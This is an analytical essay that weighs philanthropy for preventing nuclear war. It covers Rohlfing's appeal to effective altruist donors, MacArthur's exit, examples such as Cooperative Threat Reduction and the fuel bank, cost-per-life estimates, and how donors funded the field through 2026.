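Rohlfing told her London audience that the problem was tractable partly because only nine states have nuclear weapons, whereas nearly every country has to act on climate change. But the small number helps only if those states are willing to act, and any one of them can block an agreement that requires all nine. Robichaud said at the same event that some countries would never give up the material for bombs.

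Events since then have also weakened her evidence. She credited arms control with cutting the world's nuclear weapons from about 70,000 to 14,000, and noted that the United States and Russia could each deploy no more than 1,550. New START, the treaty that set that limit, expired in February 2026, as the Carnegie Corporation of New York reports, and no major agreement now constrains the two arsenals.

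Rohlfing's best example of philanthropic success is the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. She traced the idea to a Carnegie grant and to research at Harvard, and said it led to the dismantling of more than 13,000 warheads and almost 1,500 missiles. MacArthur also claims part of the credit. *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, by Benedict, Platz and Schlater, names four scholars whose work on cooperative security the foundation supported. It also describes a gathering around 1992 where MacArthur-funded experts discussed the idea with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

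Both foundations may well have helped, and they may have paid for parts of the same work, since one of the four scholars, Ash Carter, was at Harvard. But Congress passed the original law in 1991, so a meeting in 1992 would have come too late to inspire it. Benedict and colleagues also say that the programme deactivated more than 28,000 strategic warheads in Russia, over twice Rohlfing's total. The size of the achievement and each donor's share of it are therefore uncertain.

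The programme still shows how a small grant can have a very large effect. Foundations paid for the ideas, Congress paid for the work, and the collapse of the Soviet Union made the work politically possible. Robichaud concluded that donors should support people and ideas during bad periods so that they are ready when politics changes. The strategy is reasonable, but nobody can say how long donors will have to wait, and Cooperative Threat Reduction is an unusually successful case.

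The nuclear fuel bank is a more recent example, and NTI's part in it is clearer. Some countries say they must enrich their own uranium in case a supplier cuts them off, but a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. NTI offered $50 million towards a reserve of reactor fuel that such countries could draw on, and governments were to put in two dollars for each of NTI's. After about ten years of negotiation, the IAEA opened the bank in Kazakhstan. This shows that a private group can create an international institution. It is much weaker evidence that philanthropy can prevent nuclear war. The bank is meant to stop new countries acquiring the means to make weapons, and Rohlfing named no country that had given up enrichment because of it. It was also expensive, since NTI's $50 million was nearly as much as the $60 million that Rohlfing thought the whole field received from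 donors each year.

NTI has had at least one success that seems to have cost less. NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies used machine learning to search trade records for illicit sales of equipment that could help make nuclear weapons, and the US Commerce Department later sanctioned companies they had found. Rohlfing thinks similar tools could one day verify a ban on nuclear weapons. They might make cheating easier to detect, but they would not give nuclear-armed states a reason to accept the ban.

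### Whether MacArthur was right to leave

Some effective altruists have suggested that MacArthur may have had good reasons for leaving, since it had more experience of nuclear grantmaking than almost anyone. Robichaud advised against reading the exit as a verdict on the grants. He was advising Longview on nuclear grants at the time, so he was not neutral, but the evaluation supports him. The exit is poor evidence that nuclear work in general is hopeless, but decades of MacArthur grants have not produced a measurement of how much such work reduces the risk of war.

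Ford's objection is more serious, because it implies that some grants could do harm. He agrees that nuclear danger has risen, but blames Russia and China, which he says want to take territory and use nuclear threats to stop others from interfering. He would first build up American nuclear and conventional forces, hoping to give both countries a reason to negotiate. He argues that a promise not to use nuclear weapons first might encourage an attack on a small American ally.

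The two agree more than this suggests. Rohlfing accepts that the United States will keep nuclear weapons while others have them, and told 80,000 Hours that the American deterrent was "very robust" and that some modernisation probably made sense. They disagree mainly about whether the deterrent needs to be larger and which danger is greater. The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* thought an accident or false alarm was the most likely cause of escalation, which supports her view. But Bunn notes that a leader facing defeat might use a few weapons deliberately, expecting the other side to back down. American agencies reportedly put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon at 50 percent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Rohlfing is probably too quick to treat deliberate use as irrational and therefore unlikely.

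Better crisis communication could prevent both a misread alarm and the escalation of a limited strike, and respondents to the survey by Williams and colleagues rated it the most promising policy. They gave lower ratings to a no-first-use pledge and to ending leaders' sole authority to launch. Rohlfing wants to limit that authority and favours declaring that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack, which is close to a no-first-use pledge. The survey therefore gives more support to her general claim that governments can reduce the risk than to some of the changes she recommends.

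### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on tractability. It needs three assumptions:

- The annual risk of a catastrophic nuclear war is 0.5 percent, as Rohlfing estimates.
- The war would kill 100 million people, which is within the range she gives for immediate deaths.
- Spending $10 million a year lowers the annual risk by one hundredth, from 0.5 to 0.495 percent.

The third assumption is a guess. The closest thing to a source is Robichaud's remark that ten years of MacArthur grants had "perhaps" cut the risk of nuclear war by 1 percent, an effect he said was hard to measure.

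Without the grants, the expected number of deaths is 500,000 a year (0.5 percent of 100 million). If $10 million in grants cuts that by 1 percent, it saves 5,000 lives a year at $2,000 each. The most cost-effective global health charities are usually estimated to save a life for a few thousand dollars, so this would be an excellent use of money. If the effect is a hundred times smaller, the grants save 50 lives at $200,000 each.

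| Annual risk | Share of the risk removed by $10 million a year | Expected lives saved a year | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Rohlfing) | 1 in 100 | 5,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.5% (Rohlfing) | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | $200,000 |
| 0.25% (roughly the experts' median) | 1 in 100 | 2,500 | $4,000 |
| 0.05% (roughly the superforecasters' median) | 1 in 100 | 500 | $20,000 |
| 0.05% (roughly the superforecasters' median) | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | $2 million |

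The difference between Rohlfing's estimate and the superforecasters' changes the cost by a factor of ten. The estimate of the grants' effect could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and no survey or historical record reduces that uncertainty much. Assuming a larger death toll would make the grants look more cost-effective, as would counting the future generations that many effective altruists care about.

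Every row also rests on the assumption that the grants reduce the risk. Suppose a donor takes Ford's objection seriously and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a grant will raise the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. The expected benefit then falls by four-fifths, and the cost in the first row rises from $2,000 to $10,000 per life.

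## What Rohlfing asked of funders and what they did

Rohlfing appealed to effective altruists because she thought the nuclear field lacked both money and people willing to doubt deterrence. In London she praised the movement's readiness to "challenge status quo thinking" in a field where criticizing deterrence was usually taboo. In her December question session, she wrote that many of her colleagues had begun to feel like "a dying tribe", and she called effective altruists "the new vanguard". She wanted them to give money to effective groups, choose careers in nuclear and biological risk reduction, raise public awareness of the danger and help build political support for change. In return she offered the advice of NTI's experts.

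Some of her audience was already interested. Longview Philanthropy's managing director introduced the London talk, and two months later Longview launched a nuclear programme.

### How she would spend $20 million

80,000 Hours asked Rohlfing for up to three things NTI might do with another $20 million a year. She named five areas and said she would divide the money "pretty evenly", which comes to about $4 million each, or twice the annual budget of most of the groups she recommended to donors. She did not list projects, but her other answers suggest what she had in mind. The last column of the table is approximate because she sorted the groups by type of work, not by these five areas.

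| Area | What the money could buy | Groups she recommended for similar work |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term risk reduction | Work towards a "fail-safe review" of how bad information could lead the United States into nuclear war, limits on the president's sole authority to launch, and rules against cyberattacks on nuclear command systems | Chatham House, Federation of American Scientists, Arms Control Association |
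| A system that cannot fail catastrophically | Research on a verified ban on nuclear weapons, and on technology to catch cheating | N Square, Global Zero, Horizon 2045 |
| Public awareness | Education that leads voters to ask politicians about nuclear risk | *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* |
| A new generation | Degrees, internships and temporary posts in government | James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies |
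| Regional engagement | Work on tensions between major powers in Europe and Asia | European Leadership Network, Asia-Pacific Leadership Network |

The second area is the most ambitious. In London, Rohlfing accepted that a country might cheat on a ban and secretly build as many as five bombs, but thought the world would still be safer, since so few weapons could hardly disrupt civilisation. This is probably too optimistic, because a state with the only five bombs in the world could threaten its neighbours, and its rivals might rush to rebuild their own arsenals.

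Training has the clearest precedent. NTI had about 60 staff, took 25 to 30 interns a year, and lent employees to the Pentagon and the Energy Department for two or three years. Rohlfing had joined the Pentagon through a fellowship that brought in three graduates a year, a route she said had largely disappeared. Donors who pay for training cannot make governments hire the trainees.

On public awareness, Rohlfing said members of Congress had told her they agreed with NTI but never heard about the issue from constituents. She pointed to marriage equality as proof that attitudes can change within about a decade. The comparison is weak because same-sex couples gained something visible from each new law, and a country could legalize same-sex marriage without waiting for others.

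An even split also avoids the question of which work matters most. In the December session, someone asked what MacArthur should keep funding if it cut its nuclear grants by 90 percent instead of ending them. Rohlfing referred the questioner to her explanation of the exit, which contained no list of priorities. She told 80,000 Hours that she was "loath to recommend some and not others", which is understandable for someone who works with all these groups. Although the question was about places to give other than NTI, her recommendations included Horizon 2045, a project to imagine a future without nuclear weapons that NTI helps to run.

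### Prevention or limiting the damage

Rohlfing put "much more weight on prevention" than on preparing to recover from a nuclear war. If prevention works, she said, nobody will need the preparations. Real resilience would mean redesigning and decentralising the systems for power, food, banking and trade. She thought that would be even harder than reducing nuclear risk. She still wanted research on the effects of nuclear war, because without it nobody would know which systems to strengthen first.

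In his own interview with 80,000 Hours, Ruhl, of Founders Pledge, instead emphasized ways of stopping a nuclear war after the first weapons go off. He wanted donors to fund this work because the largest wars would do by far the most harm. He compared nuclear policy to a town that has traffic lights but no seat belts. His team searched grant databases and estimated that only about 3.3 percent of philanthropic nuclear funding over roughly ten years had gone to such work. Most of the experts who saw the estimate thought it was too high.

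Ruhl's most concrete example was the hotlines between leaders. After an American spy plane made an emergency landing on China's Hainan Island in 2001, Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated American calls. The link between Washington and Moscow may have a different weakness, since a public assessment from the 1990s found that it was not designed to work during a war. Founders Pledge gave $2.4 million over three years to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the Carnegie Corporation, to study such problems.

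But making nuclear war less destructive might make leaders more willing to risk one. Ruhl replied that leaders do not weigh death tolls so finely and, as far as he could tell, do not consider nuclear winter at all. His reply is plausible for food reserves but less so for shelters, which a government might think make a war winnable. He also had little evidence for it. He offered to bet on how decision-makers would behave in an experimental war game, but had no results from one.

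Rohlfing's objection to resilience hardly applies to a better hotline, which would cost far less than redesigning an economy. Her first area even included reducing the consequences if deterrence fails. She and Ruhl could probably agree on many individual grants, but not on what share of a budget they should get.

### Patience or reshaping

Robichaud told the London audience that there was a role for "modest and patient philanthropy". The United States, Russia and China were too hostile for much arms control, he said, and the US Senate was unlikely to approve any treaty. He therefore advised continuing to support people and ideas, even without a clear route to a goal. He likened this to funding AI safety, where donors were building a field before anyone knew what the answers would look like.

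Rohlfing said she was "a little bit more optimistic" about immediate progress and cited talks between the United States and Russia on strategic stability. Robichaud's forecast has been more accurate, since Russia invaded Ukraine four months later and, by Longview Philanthropy's account, no successor to New START is under negotiation.

His comparison with AI safety is less convincing. In 2021 AI safety was a young field preparing for systems nobody had built yet, so new researchers had a good chance of finding new ideas. Nuclear specialists had been producing ideas for 70 years, and MacArthur's evaluators later found them better at research than at winning public support. If the field lacks political will, more research alone will not help much. A patient donor could also wait decades without learning whether the grants were any good. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance* argues that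 funding is unlikely to grow unless donors change their expectations about impact or have a new reason to give.

In her 2022 paper, Toma argued that donors should not simply replace MacArthur's grants one for one, but should fund lobbying, mass campaigns and political action committees, which give money to candidates for office. She could recall the field hiring a public relations firm only once in 15 years, for the successful campaign to ratify New START. She knew of only two groups focused on nuclear weapons that did this kind of political work, the Ploughshares Fund and the Council for a Livable World. One reason there are so few is that American donors cannot deduct gifts for lobbying or campaigns from their taxes. Toma admitted that she did not know how well lobbying works, which is a large gap in her case for spending more on it.

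She also thought some groups should merge or close, and had closed one herself. Some effective altruists suggested that such "creative destruction" might help the field by making room for new approaches. Founders Pledge saw an opening for a large new donor, who could correct the field's course as well as fill a gap. The brain drain that Toma feared is an argument against this. She warned that it is much harder to build a field from nothing than to repair an existing one.

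MacArthur's exit hurt the groups that had depended on its funding, whether or not their work was good. This undermines the argument for letting groups fail, which assumes that the weakest will go first. Toma sensibly advised new funders to find the groups most at risk, help the highly effective ones at once, and then look for promising programmes that healthier organisations might cut.

Rohlfing hoped that new donors would reshape the field, but a donor large enough to do that can also do a lot of harm by leaving, as MacArthur's exit had just shown.

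### Longview and the FTX Future Fund

Longview started its programme in December 2021. In its announcement, *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, it described the planned $10 million as an initial limit that could rise substantially. The first grant went to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder associated with effective altruism, gave $500,000 over two years to support Robichaud's work at Longview, according to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking* (2022).

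A second source of money, the FTX Future Fund, seemed likely to be much larger. It opened in early 2022, financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its programmes covered relations between great powers and recovery from global catastrophes. 80,000 Hours recommended the fund to listeners at the end of Rohlfing's interview, and Toma's paper praised Bankman-Fried for understanding the importance of political power.

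FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund's staff resigned. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. In December 2022 Longview changed its announcement to say that the size of its nuclear programme was "to be determined as we seek new funders". It gave no reason. The timing fits a link with FTX, but that is a guess. Within six months of Toma's paper, the $10 million a year she had expected from Longview was in doubt.

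### What funders support now

Rohlfing continued to call for more funding. NTI's *Rohlfing Calls for New Thinking and Increased Funding in Nuclear Field* describes a University of Pennsylvania event, apparently in 2023 or 2024, where she urged students to bring new strategies to the field.

The main remaining funders now pool some of their money. In April 2025 they launched the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with up to $10.2 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York promised up to $4 million of this over two years, according to its announcement, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025). The rest came from Longview, Founders Pledge, the PAX sapiens foundation and an anonymous donor. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* explains that most promising projects had needed more than one funder could give. Spread over two years,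 the consortium's money comes to about $5 million a year, roughly a third of what MacArthur used to give, and much of it comes from funders already in the field.

The first 12 awards ranged from $190,000 to $680,000. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists Longview as a supporter of ten projects, Carnegie of eight, PAX sapiens of five and Founders Pledge of one. Three of the projects concern weapons or conflict in space. The University of Wisconsin–Madison received $491,000 to model the effects of nuclear war, a subject Rohlfing had wanted donors to fund. None of the groups she recommended leads a project, but the institute that houses the James Martin Center is a partner in one.

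For its second round, the consortium asked for work on three subjects:

- how crises escalate
- how to monitor and verify what states are doing
- how to strengthen institutions and expertise

The consortium offered grants of up to $1 million and planned to announce decisions in late autumn or winter 2026. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), it does not typically prioritise public awareness campaigns unless they have a clear route to influencing decisions. Rohlfing and Toma had largely agreed on this point, but the funders took the opposite view. They may have had no choice, since $5 million would not pay for much of a national campaign.

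Carnegie spends some of its own money on public awareness. In September 2025 it renewed its funding for a series of opinion pieces on nuclear weapons (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *The New York Times Company*, 2025). The latest grants Carnegie describes also include workshops to improve media coverage and a programme for young specialists.

Longview's present priorities are further from Rohlfing's. Robichaud leads the programme, and much of it follows his 2021 advice. It pays for training, unofficial diplomacy and policy proposals that governments could use when an opportunity comes. But Longview calls its first focus area "future-proofing nuclear deterrence", meaning research on how AI-enabled targeting, missile defence and weapons in space could upset the present balance. Rohlfing wanted to replace deterrence. The research could help do that if it shows that deterrence cannot be made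 safe, but Longview's stated aim is more modest.

Ploughshares, formerly the Ploughshares Fund, is closer to Rohlfing on disarmament and public campaigning. Its *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026) credits people and governments together with cutting the world's arsenals since 1981 and says they "can finish the job". It also recalls a 2017 campaign in which Ploughshares grantees collected nearly half a million signatures against the first use of nuclear weapons. Ploughshares also has to raise the money it gives away, and it was asking the public for year-end gifts when it published this.

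No new donor on MacArthur's scale appears to have entered the field. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, joined the consortium in January 2026. The most prominent new money described as nuclear philanthropy is for energy, not for preventing nuclear war. In May 2026 the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) and Singapore's Temasek Trust announced a coalition to finance nuclear power. NTI may benefit as a partner in another energy project, the Nuclear Scaling Initiative, which began with a $5 million gift and later received $3.5 million from the Bezos Earth Fund, according to Nuclear News' *The Nuclear Scaling Initiative* (2026).

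### Choosing between nuclear war, pandemics and AI

Many of the donors Rohlfing addressed could also fund work on pandemics or AI, which she listed with nuclear war and climate change among the most immediate threats to humanity. When someone asked how NTI chose between nuclear and biological work, she said that it had to do both "in parallel and with urgency", an answer that doesn't help a donor decide where to give additional money.

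In 2020, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. On those figures, to be worth as much to donors who count only permanent losses, a nuclear grant would have to cut nuclear risk by 100 times as large a share as an AI grant of the same size cuts AI risk, and by about 33 times as large a share as a pandemic grant cuts pandemic risk.

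That is possible, because a grant may reduce risk more in a smaller field. Suppose that a 1 percent increase in any field's funding reduces that field's risk by the same percentage. If nuclear work receives $32 million a year, as Ruhl estimated, a nuclear grant would match an AI grant of the same size only if annual spending on AI safety were at least $3.2 billion. The threshold for pandemic work would be about $1.1 billion. A donor who thought Ord's nuclear figure was ten times too low would divide both thresholds by ten. Donors who mainly want to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths have less reason to rank nuclear war so far below AI and pandemics.

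Estimating each risk separately may also undervalue nuclear work. Toma, drawing partly on Robichaud, argued that governments frightened by a nuclear war might rely on AI in unsafe ways, and that breaking the taboo on nuclear weapons could make large-scale biological warfare more likely. If so, preventing the first nuclear war would also reduce these other dangers, though nobody seems to have estimated by how much.

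Some grants could directly address both nuclear and AI risk. Ruhl suggested that governments could use a reliable hotline to explain an accident with an AI system as well as an accidental launch. A study of why Chinese leaders leave such calls unanswered would be cheap, and few other donors are likely to pay for it. To compete with a good AI or pandemic grant, the study would need a realistic chance of getting those leaders to answer.
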